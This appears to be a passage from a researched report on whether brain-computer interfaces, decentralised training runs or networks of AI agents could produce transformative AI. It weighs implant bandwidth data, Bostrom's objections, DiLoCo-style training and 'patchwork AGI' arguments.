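The signals change over time, partly because electrodes shift, so a decoder loses accuracy. Neuralink's participants used to spend about 55 minutes a week recalibrating. In October the company announced that it had trained a model on more than 50,000 hours of recordings to cope with these changes. According to CHIP.pl's *50 tysięcy godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki* (2026), some users now need 10 minutes a week, and in one experiment a decoder still worked about 20 months after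 calibration.

Electrodes can also write to the nervous system by passing small currents that make nearby neurons fire. Cochlear implants restore some hearing this way, and Neuralink is developing Blindsight, a device that would stimulate the brain to restore some vision. Writing is much cruder than reading because a current activates many neurons at once, and nobody knows what pattern of activity would make someone understand a mathematical proof.

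### How fast people can communicate with them

Researchers often measure cursor control in bits per second. If a screen has N possible targets, and the user makes c correct and w wrong selections in t seconds, a common formula is

bits per second = log₂(N − 1) × (c − w) / t

On a grid of 900 squares, each selection conveys about 9.8 bits. A user who selects 72 correct squares and 3 wrong ones in a minute scores 11.3 bits per second. One Neuralink participant reached 11.32 bits per second in 2026, beating the company's previous record of 10.39.

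Neuralink claims that this is better than most able-bodied people can do. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) reported that, by Neuralink's own figures, able-bodied people typically manage 8 to 10 bits per second with a mouse. ETV Bharat noted that nobody has independently checked the comparison. Laboratories also use different tasks and formulas, so their scores are hard to compare.

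A high cursor score doesn't imply fast writing, because text is much more predictable than a random square on a grid. English carries roughly one bit of information per character. At five characters per word, dividing words per minute by 12 gives a rough rate in bits per second. The table doesn't account for errors, and its figures for healthy people are typical speeds.

| Method | Words per minute | Reported errors | Approximate bits per second |
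|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined handwriting, Stanford, 2021 | 18 | 5.9% of characters | 1.5 |
| Attempted speech, Stanford, 2023 | 62 | 23.8% of words | 5.2 |
| Attempted speech, UC Davis, 2024 | 32 | 2.5% of words | 2.7 |
| Imagined finger typing, Neuralink, January 2026 | Up to 40 | Not given | 3.3 |
| Attempted speech, Neuralink, October 2026 | 75 | 5.8% of words | 6.3 |
| Healthy person typing | About 50 | | 4.2 |
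| Healthy person talking | About 150 | | 12.5 |

The 2021 result and the 2023 error rate come from a table by Live in the Future, a technology site. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026) gives the finger-typing speed, which participants reached by assigning ten letters to ten imagined fingers. Neuralink's speech result is preliminary and comes from one participant, according to El Español's *La telepatía de Elon Musk coge forma* (2026).

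The fastest implant is therefore somewhat faster than an ordinary typist and about half as fast as ordinary speech. Clubic's *Je parle avec mon esprit !* reported a delay of a few seconds while Neuralink's speech system turned brain signals into sound.

For someone who can't speak, even 32 words a minute is a large improvement. The UC Davis participant, a 45-year-old man with the progressive paralysing disease ALS, used his implant for more than 248 hours of conversation, according to HotHardware's *Researchers Develop Brain-Computer Interface That Turns Inner Thoughts To Speech*. In June 2026, researchers from the same consortium, BrainGate, reported that a man with ALS had used a speech implant at home for nearly two years, with over 99% of words correct and no researchers present.

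The benefit may not last. A Dutch woman with ALS relied on a different implant for years, but it worked less well as her disease progressed, and she stopped using it at home in 2023 (Impact Lab, *Breakthrough in Brain-Computer Interfaces*, 2024).

### Four companies in late 2026

Neuralink has given implants to more than 30 people since January 2024. Its first participant lost much of his signal when electrode threads pulled out of his brain tissue. Musk estimated that about 400 of the second participant's 1,024 electrodes were providing signals, according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second 'successful' human Neuralink implant*. Neuralink says that after it made changes, signals improved in 18 of the next 20 people.

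On 25 November 2026, Neuralink announced that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had allowed it to begin LINK, a pivotal trial in people with ALS. A pivotal trial is the large study a company uses to seek permission to sell a device. Silverman stresses in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the FDA has not approved the implant itself.

Synchron, an American competitor, avoids open brain surgery. Surgeons insert its mesh of electrodes, the Stentrode, through a vein in the neck and guide it to a blood vessel beside the motor cortex. Ten people tried the first version and learned to send messages and shop online. In November, iXBT reported that Synchron had stopped recruiting for trials of the second version because of a faulty cable. The company says the fault posed no danger to patients, but it is redesigning the whole system and has not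 yet begun a pivotal trial.

Paradromics, based in Texas, first implanted its device in a person for long-term use in June 2026. The participant now uses it to speak through a synthetic voice, send texts and make phone calls, according to a company press release (Paradromics, 2026).

Merge Labs is much further from a product, and a commercial version may take years or even decades. The Decoder's *OpenAI invests in Merge Labs, a brain-computer interface startup* reported that the company raised $252 million in January 2026 and wants to use ultrasound instead of electrodes. OpenAI described BCIs as a more natural way for people to work with AI. If ultrasound worked well enough without brain surgery, Merge could offer its device to healthy people much more easily than Neuralink could.

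None of these companies can yet sell a BCI for general use. China granted the world's first commercial approval in early 2026, to a Neuracle Technology system that restores some hand movement after spinal injuries (Fierce Biotech's *Epia Neuro launches with BCI device to help stroke patients* (2026)).

### Musk's bandwidth argument

Musk thinks people are already partly merged with their phones and computers, but are limited by how slowly they can send information out. A screen shows them a lot at once, but they reply by typing with their thumbs or on a keyboard. As AI gets faster, a person who can send only a few words a second has less influence on what it does. If an implant made that output thousands of times faster, people might be able to direct AI closely enough to keep up with it.

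On 30 October 2026, Musk predicted that Neuralink's output would "vastly exceed the fastest human speech or typing in a few years". Results to date don't suggest such a rapid rise. Stanford's system produced about 47 correct words a minute in 2023, and Neuralink's produced about 71 in 2026. If the best result kept rising by half about every three years, it would take about six more years to match ordinary conversation. This estimate is a rough extrapolation from two patients in different studies, and better electrodes could speed up progress.

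Paradromics has the most encouraging evidence for Musk. *Information transfer rate exceeds 200 bits/second in a high-density intracortical brain-computer interface* (Perkins, Trumpis and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 200 bits per second on the company's own benchmark, and estimates about 10 for electrodes on the brain's surface and about 1 for devices inside blood vessels. But the tests were preclinical, so they measured how much information the implant could collect and not how quickly a person could decide what to send, which might still limit the rate even with better electrodes.

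### Bostrom's objections

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom gave several reasons to doubt that implants would make healthy people much more intelligent. Surgery can cause infection, bleeding or cognitive decline, and electrodes can move. He cited a study in which Parkinson's patients with deep brain implants did worse than a comparison group on verbal fluency and memory. A paralysed person might reasonably accept such risks, but a healthy researcher would want a very large benefit before doing so.

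By January 2026, Neuralink had reported no serious harm from its device in 21 participants. With so few people, the true risk of serious harm could still be as high as 13% (at 95% confidence, since 0.87²¹ is about 0.05). A healthy programmer would probably want much stronger evidence of safety before getting the implant.

Bostrom also pointed out that healthy people already have an excellent connection to computers through their eyes. The retina can transmit nearly 10 million bits per second, and a large part of the brain specialises in interpreting its signals. An implant that delivered data elsewhere in the brain would lack that specialised processing.

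Musk can fairly reply that this covers only input, while he is worried about output. An implant that sent each candidate move to an engine without any typing could help a player a lot in one-minute chess, but it would make no difference in correspondence chess, where players have days to think. Most research is closer to correspondence chess, because people usually spend longer deciding what to ask an AI than typing the question.

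Bostrom's most important objection was that the brain's own processing would limit any gain. Sending more data into the brain wouldn't make someone think or learn faster unless the neural machinery that interprets the data also improved, and that machinery includes almost the whole brain. Replacing all of it would mean building an artificial general intelligence, and anyone who could do that could run the AI on an ordinary computer without surgery.

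This argument is strongest against a complete replacement. A partial one might still help, for example by giving someone a perfect memory of everything they had read. But a phone or an AI assistant already provides much of that benefit, so the implant would have to be considerably better than looking things up.

Brains also lack a common format. *SRG 4* summarises Bostrom's argument that each person represents concepts in their own way, so one brain can't simply download knowledge from another. Two people may both understand calculus, but there is no set of neurons that a machine could copy from one to the other.

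### Is human thought limited to ten bits per second?

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), the Caltech neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated that human behaviour carries only about 10 bits per second, although the senses take in about a billion. A fast typist who writes 120 words a minute, for example, produces 10 bits per second.

Finger speed doesn't seem to be the main limit. A memory champion can memorise a shuffled pack of cards in about 13 seconds. The order of the pack contains log₂(52!), or about 226 bits, so the champion absorbs about 17 bits per second without having to move quickly. Zheng and Meister predicted that even through an implant, Musk would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second, and suggested that he could use a telephone instead.

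Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski replied in *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second* (2025) that this estimate neglects much of what the brain does to control the body. Someone walking over rough ground, for example, constantly makes fine adjustments without consciously choosing them. This is a good objection to treating 10 bits per second as the speed of the whole brain, but it helps Musk's argument less, because the signals that keep a person upright would be of little use for directing an AI.

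The estimate also depends on how predictable one assumes behaviour to be. Christophe Coupé and colleagues calculated in 2019 that speech in 17 languages carries about 39 bits per second. They took less account of context, which often lets a listener guess the next word. Even that rate is only about four times Zheng and Meister's figure, while Musk's argument requires an improvement of several orders of magnitude.

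A more promising reply for Musk is that people have rich thoughts they can't easily put into words. An architect who imagines a building could perhaps send the whole picture at once. But Zheng and Meister suspect that mental images feel much more detailed than they are. Someone who imagines a tiger, for instance, usually can't count its stripes. Nobody has yet tested a high-bandwidth implant in a healthy person, so their prediction could be wrong, but existing results give little reason to expect that.

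### What BCIs could add at best

**Training data.** AI systems might learn something from brain recordings that they can't learn from text. Synchron and the chipmaker Nvidia plan to train a model directly on neural activity, which Synchron's chief executive, Tom Oxley, describes as learning from human cognition at its source (Fierce Biotech's *Synchron and Nvidia set sights on AI model*). Recordings might show when a person notices a mistake or finds an argument convincing, which would be more informative feedback than a thumbs-up click.

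Neuralink's 50,000 hours would yield about 9 trillion numbers if the company stored a spike count from each of 1,024 electrodes 50 times a second. That is nearly two-thirds the number of tokens DeepSeek used to train V3, but the data are noisy and repetitive, and they come mostly from parts of the brain that control movement. At 10 bits per second, the users' deliberate choices over the same period would fill only about 225 megabytes. To learn how people reason, a company would probably need recordings from other brain areas in many more people, and paying experts to explain their reasoning would be far cheaper.

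**Faster researchers.** Suppose a researcher spends one hour of an eight-hour day dictating instructions to AI agents, enough time for 9,000 words at 150 words a minute. An implant that made dictation instantaneous would save her that hour, so she could do her day's work 8/7, or about 1.14, times as fast. She would save the full hour only if she never had to stop and think while dictating. Even then, the gain would be much smaller than the 1.7-fold speed-up that METR's tentative estimate implies for AI assistance at Anthropic.

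A developer with its own BCI company could offer the devices to its researchers first. Neuralink has tested letting users activate an agent from Grok, Musk's chatbot, by thinking "Hey Neuralink", and OpenAI is helping Merge Labs with its research. But a 14% advantage in one part of the work would do little to change which developer leads, and a rival could get most of that advantage by having its staff use voice input.

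**Links between brains.** Musk has predicted "conceptual telepathy", in which people exchange ideas without words. Brains lack a common format, but AI might learn to translate between two of them, much as a decoder learns to translate one person's signals into speech. Neuralink hopes to train a single model on data from many participants, which would show whether their brains have enough in common for this. Movement is an easy case, though, because everyone has similar hands and the computer can check where the cursor should go, whereas there is no such check for whether somebody has received the right idea.

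If translation worked, a group of linked researchers might understand one another far better than they could in a meeting. This would be closer to Bostrom's route through networks and organisations than to making an individual smarter. Linking researchers this way is the most valuable of these possibilities and the furthest from anything demonstrated.

### Trials take longer than AI models

Neuralink received permission to test its device in people in May 2023 and took three and a half years to reach a pivotal trial. That trial will follow participants for 24 months after surgery, according to AiSeek's *Neuralink gains FDA approval for first pivotal brain‑computer implant trial* (2026). If recruitment takes all of 2027, the last participant will finish in late 2029, and the FDA will need time to review the results. Neuralink might be able to apply earlier with partial results. Approval would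 cover only patients like those in the trial. American doctors can legally use an approved device for other purposes, but few would operate on a healthy brain without evidence of a benefit.

AI could change a great deal in that time. At the recent pace of progress, the best models would gain about 45 ECI points by the end of 2029, more than the 40-point gap between GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra. Someone who received an implant in the LINK trial in January 2027 would still have ten months of follow-up left in March 2028, OpenAI's target date for its automated AI researcher.

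Neuralink aims to begin giving implants to healthy people by 2030, according to УНІАН's *Творець ChatGPT зайнявся розробкою технології об'єднання мозку людини з ШІ*. Its schedules have tended to slip. At the end of 2025, Musk promised high-volume production and almost fully automated surgery in 2026 (Becker's Hospital Review's *Elon Musk*). The number of participants then rose from 21 in January to just over 30 in November, about one a month. At that rate, giving implants to a team of 100 researchers would take about eight years.

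For BCIs to matter before transformative AI arrives, several things would all have to be true:

- Transformative AI would have to take until well into the 2030s, because progress slowed or governments held it back.
- Somebody would need to make a device that healthy researchers were willing to use, probably one that didn't require brain surgery.
- The device would have to do something for them that a screen and a microphone could not.
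- Human thinking would still have to be limiting AI research when the device became available.

If these four conditions were independent and each had an even chance of being met, the chance of all four would be about 6%. They aren't independent, since a long delay would give engineers more time to improve the devices. But an even chance seems generous for the third condition, given Zheng and Meister's estimate and how well healthy people already do with ordinary tools.

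According to Inc. Russia, Altman wrote in 2017 that people and machines might merge at any time between 2025 and 2075. For most of that range, the merge could easily come after transformative AI. So far AI has helped BCIs much more than BCIs have helped AI, because machine learning turns noisy neural spikes into sentences. If AI systems take over most scientific research, they could also design better implants and perhaps produce a safe one sooner.

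## Decentralised training and networks of agents

Computers are much easier to link than brains, and networks of computers might produce transformative AI without any one person or organisation building it. Many computer owners could train one model together over the internet. Alternatively, general capability could come from many specialised AI systems that trade services with each other.

A training run spread across many sites can still have a single owner. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a 10-gigawatt training run across a dozen sites, so that a company would not need to find that much electricity in one place. The company would still direct the whole project. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes this from community-driven training over the internet, where the computers belong to different people.

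### Why ordinary training needs fast links

In ordinary training, groups of chips each hold a copy of the same model, process a share of a batch of text and calculate a gradient, a list of numbers showing how to adjust every parameter. The groups average their gradients and all make the same adjustment before starting the next batch. This happens several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, so data centres need links that carry hundreds of gigabits a second.

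A home internet connection typically uploads about 60 megabits a second. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates how long DeepSeek's V3 would take to train over such connections. Each machine would have to send and receive a 32-bit number for every one of V3's 671 billion parameters:

2 × 671 billion × 32 bits / 60 million bits per second ≈ 8 days per update

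V3's training took about 235,000 updates, so the whole run would take more than 5,000 years.

### How DiLoCo reduces communication

*DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023) proposed a way for sites with poor connections to train a model together. Each site starts with the same copy of the model, trains it on its own data for many steps without contacting the others, then calculates how much each parameter has changed. The sites average these changes, use the result to update the shared model, and repeat the process from there.

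Suppose a parameter starts at 10, and after 500 steps three sites have moved it to 7, 8 and 9. The average change is −2, so the simplest version of the method sets the shared value to 8. The sites have exchanged updates once instead of 500 times. DiLoCo also adds momentum, which carries over some of the movement from earlier rounds.

In the DiLoCo experiments, eight workers matched ordinary training while communicating 500 times less. For V3, that would cut 5,000 years to about 11. Sites can also send less in each exchange. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which each site sent only the 64 largest of every 4,096 changes. Each change took 14 bits, including its position in the list, instead of 32, so the messages were about 146 times smaller (64 × 32/14). The sites also exchanged messages only once every 30 steps, which brought the total reduction in communication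 to roughly 4,400 times.

These methods waste some compute because the copies drift apart between exchanges. Epoch AI reports that going from one site to eight wastes about a third of the compute, so the run needs 1.5 times as much for the same result. If every further eightfold increase in sites raised the requirement by the same factor, 10,000 sites would need about six times as much compute as one. Each site must also have enough memory for the whole model, which rules out home computers for large models.

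*Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) reduced the memory each computer needed by giving it only a few of the model's layers, and compressed the signals between layers about a hundredfold. Over 40 days, 330 contributors' machines, mostly with consumer graphics chips, trained a model with 8.6 billion parameters. Contributors came and went throughout, and the network was 63% as efficient as a cluster of H100s.

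### The INTELLECT runs

Prime Intellect, a start-up that promotes decentralised training, has produced three models that show which parts of the work are easiest to share.

| Model | Parameters | Decentralised work | Centralised work |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | Pre-training, at up to eight data centres on three continents | Apparently the later tuning |
| INTELLECT-2 (2025) | 32 billion | Generating practice answers, on more than 800 machines | Updating the model |
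| INTELLECT-3 (2025) | 106 billion | None | Tuning, on up to 512 H200 chips |

Thirty providers contributed computers to train the model INTELLECT-1. Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues (2024) report in *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* that when the machines were spread around the world, they trained independently for about 38 minutes and then spent a median of nearly 8 minutes exchanging updates to the model, so they were training 83% of the time. The model was weak. Epoch AI estimates that it would score around 98 on Epoch's capabilities index, 28 points below GPT-4.

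Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2 with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training rewards the attempts that succeed. Computers can generate attempts without waiting for each other, so slow connections between them matter less. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) reports that contributors did about four-fifths of the computing, while a trusted central cluster updated the model. But Prime Intellect started from QwQ-32B, a model the Chinese company Alibaba had already trained, and improved it only slightly. Its score on one mathematics test rose from 76.6 to 78.8, and its score for following instructions fell from 83.4 to 81.5.

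Prime Intellect's *INTELLECT-3* (2025) describes a model built on one from Z.ai, and Epoch AI classes the training run as centralised. So the INTELLECT models became larger, but the community's share of the work did not. Prime Intellect decentralised all of pre-training only for the smallest model.

### Catching up with the frontier

In December 2025, Epoch AI found that the largest decentralised pre-training runs had used about 1,000 times less compute than the largest frontier models. Decentralised runs had been growing about 20-fold a year since 2020, and frontier runs about fivefold. If both rates continued, the gap would shrink by a factor of four each year, and closing it would take

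ln 1,000 / ln 4 ≈ 5 years

That means the end of 2030. Epoch AI gives five and a half years, presumably because it used unrounded figures.

The result depends heavily on the 20-fold rate. At tenfold a year, catching up would take ten years, and at fivefold it would never happen. INTELLECT-1 used about 6 × 10^22 operations in 2024. In March 2026, Lidin and colleagues called the training run for the Covenant model the largest of its kind. It used about 4.8 × 10^23 operations, based on the model's 72 billion parameters and 1.1 trillion training tokens. That is eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1 used 16 months earlier, or roughly fivefold growth a year, which is no faster than the frontier. Two runs are too few to establish a trend, but they don't suggest that the gap is closing.

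0G Labs (2026), a competitor, says it had already trained a model with 107 billion parameters in July 2025. Its press release doesn't give the number of training tokens, so the amount of compute used is unknown. A larger model can use less compute than a smaller one if it trains on less text.

A shortage of computers could stop the growth of decentralised training well before 2030. Folding@home, in which volunteers' computers simulated proteins, is the largest collaborative computing project so far. Epoch AI calculates that a network with its peak speed could do about 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days, about as many as GPT-4's training used. The machines that run Bitcoin are worth about $30 billion. They can't train AI, but the same money spent on AI chips could support a training run of about 3 × 10^27 operations, 5,000 times the largest decentralised runs of 2025.

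Even that would not be enough, because the frontier keeps moving. Growing 20-fold a year for five years multiplies to 3.2 million-fold. At that pace, a decentralised network would reach Bitcoin's scale in under three years and would then need far more money than Bitcoin has attracted. By comparison, $30 billion is about 4% of what the four largest technology companies planned to invest in 2026.

Contributors also need a reason to take part. Bitcoin pays its miners, whereas anyone can use an open model for free, even if they didn't help train it. The Covenant run rewarded contributors through a blockchain and scored each update by whether it improved the model. It still averaged only about 17 contributors per round, each expected to have at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, far more than a hobbyist is likely to own. Avraham and colleagues hope to solve the incentive problem by never letting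 any participant hold the complete model, so that the contributors could own it together and keep its value.

The evidence supports the claim that decentralised training works, but not the broader claim in Fair Observer's *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026) that it has overcome every major objection, including those about cost and scale. On a widely used test of general knowledge, the Covenant model scored 67.1%, slightly above the 65.6% of Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023.

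Decentralised training would have a better chance of producing transformative AI first if governments stopped large data centres from training more powerful models. If the compute used in decentralised runs kept growing 20-fold a year, it would then close a 1,000-fold gap in about 2.3 years. Epoch AI points out that rules that rely on inspecting large data centres might miss decentralised runs.

Even then, a single organisation might count as the model's builder. In the Covenant run, one team chose the model's design and data, and adjusted the training when progress stalled. Pluralis, the company behind Agora, operated the service that admitted contributors. If the builder is the organisation that directs the training, these companies would qualify, although other people owned most of the computers.

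### From Bostrom's networks to Drexler's services

Bostrom's route through networks and organisations doesn't require anyone to train a single model. EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence*, building on his definition, defines a collective superintelligence as many smaller intellects whose combined performance far exceeds that of any existing system across many very general fields.

Bostrom argued that humanity has already become much more intelligent as a group. *From HLAI to Superintelligence*, a set of notes on his book, lists causes such as language, writing, printing, larger populations and better ways of organising people. Further gains would probably be larger on problems that a group can divide into parts and check separately than on a difficult proof that one person has to hold in their head.

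Bostrom also discussed the idea that the internet might "wake up". In a passage reproduced in organism.earth's *All quotes from Nick Bostrom’s*, he calls it conceivable that a web-based system could lack only one crucial ingredient for explosive growth. A small group that supplied this ingredient might get credit for being first, even though millions of people had built the rest.

The members of Bostrom's networks are mainly people. Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) instead describes general intelligence as a property of many AI services working together, such as one that translates documents and another that designs circuits. No single system has to do everything, as long as the whole can provide whatever someone needs. In a 2018 talk at EA Global, Drexler said that "comprehensive" in "comprehensive AI services" takes the place of "general" in AGI. He regarded AI agents as useful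 products of such a system, not as its centre.

Thousands of companies could supply these services to one another, as Hanson would expect, or one firm could own most of them, so we can't infer from the division of labour how many builders there would be.

### AGI assembled from many agents

In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind apply a similar idea to today's AI agents. They think AGI might first appear as a "patchwork" of agents, none of which is an AGI by itself. In their example, one agent receives a request for a financial report. It asks a second agent to find company filings, a third to extract the figures and a fourth to write code that analyses them, then combines the results. The group can produce the report even if no member could do so alone.

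The main reason to expect such networks is cost. A frontier model is too expensive for most tasks, so businesses use cheaper ones where they can. Suppose a business has 100 tasks and only ten need an expensive model. AISI found costs of $12.50 a task for Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for V4-Pro. At those costs, sending the other 90 tasks to V4-Pro cuts the bill from $1,250 to about $150.

Agents need a common way to find and instruct each other. Tomašev and colleagues expect standards such as Anthropic's Model Context Protocol to matter as much as the agents' skills. The network will grow slowly if connecting agents remains difficult, but if it becomes nearly effortless, a better program for assigning tasks could suddenly make many existing agents much more capable as a group.

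The argument is weaker if individual models improve quickly. Tomašev and colleagues wrote in December 2025 that most models could not complete software tasks that take a person three hours. METR has since estimated that Claude Mythos Preview can complete tasks that take a person 16 hours or more. A single model that can do every part of a job may be easier to manage than a network. The human–machine experiments also showed that a team can do worse than its best member.

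### Whose capability is it?

The main objection to calling this an origin without a single builder is that the component models still come from a few firms. Thousands of agents with different names and tools may all run on Claude or GPT. Tomašev and colleagues note that a network's members might be copies of one base model. In the cost example, $125 of the $150 goes to the developer of the expensive model. That developer could raise its prices, withdraw access or keep its next model for itself.

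Even if other organisations trained the agents in a network, one can argue that the capability belongs to the network as a whole. Tomašev and colleagues compare such a network to a research institution that solves problems no single scholar could. We credit the institution with its discoveries, even though its staff trained at universities elsewhere.

This is a good reply if the parts are replaceable. Suppose a network does 80% of an economy's work, and its operators can replace any model with a competitor's without losing much. No model developer could then reasonably claim to have built the whole network. If the network stops working without one company's model, that company has a much stronger claim. Open-weight models make replacement easier, but they trail the best closed models by months, which matters most for the hardest tasks.

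A single company can also run the whole network. Anthropic, for example, runs about 30,000 internal agents, which have access to models that outsiders can't use. If such a network became the first AGI, it would be a collective intelligence in Bostrom's sense, but it would have one owner. Independent agents in a market would have to overcome the company's better models and its ability to share private information among its own agents.

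A network with no single owner has its best chance of producing transformative AI first if the term means AI that replaces people in at least half of economically useful work, since many companies could pass that threshold together. Tomašev and colleagues warn that a patchwork AGI might not arrive at a clear moment, and suggest watching for networks that routinely solve a wide range of problems their members can't solve alone. Economists might be able to date the change only years later, from employment and productivity figures.
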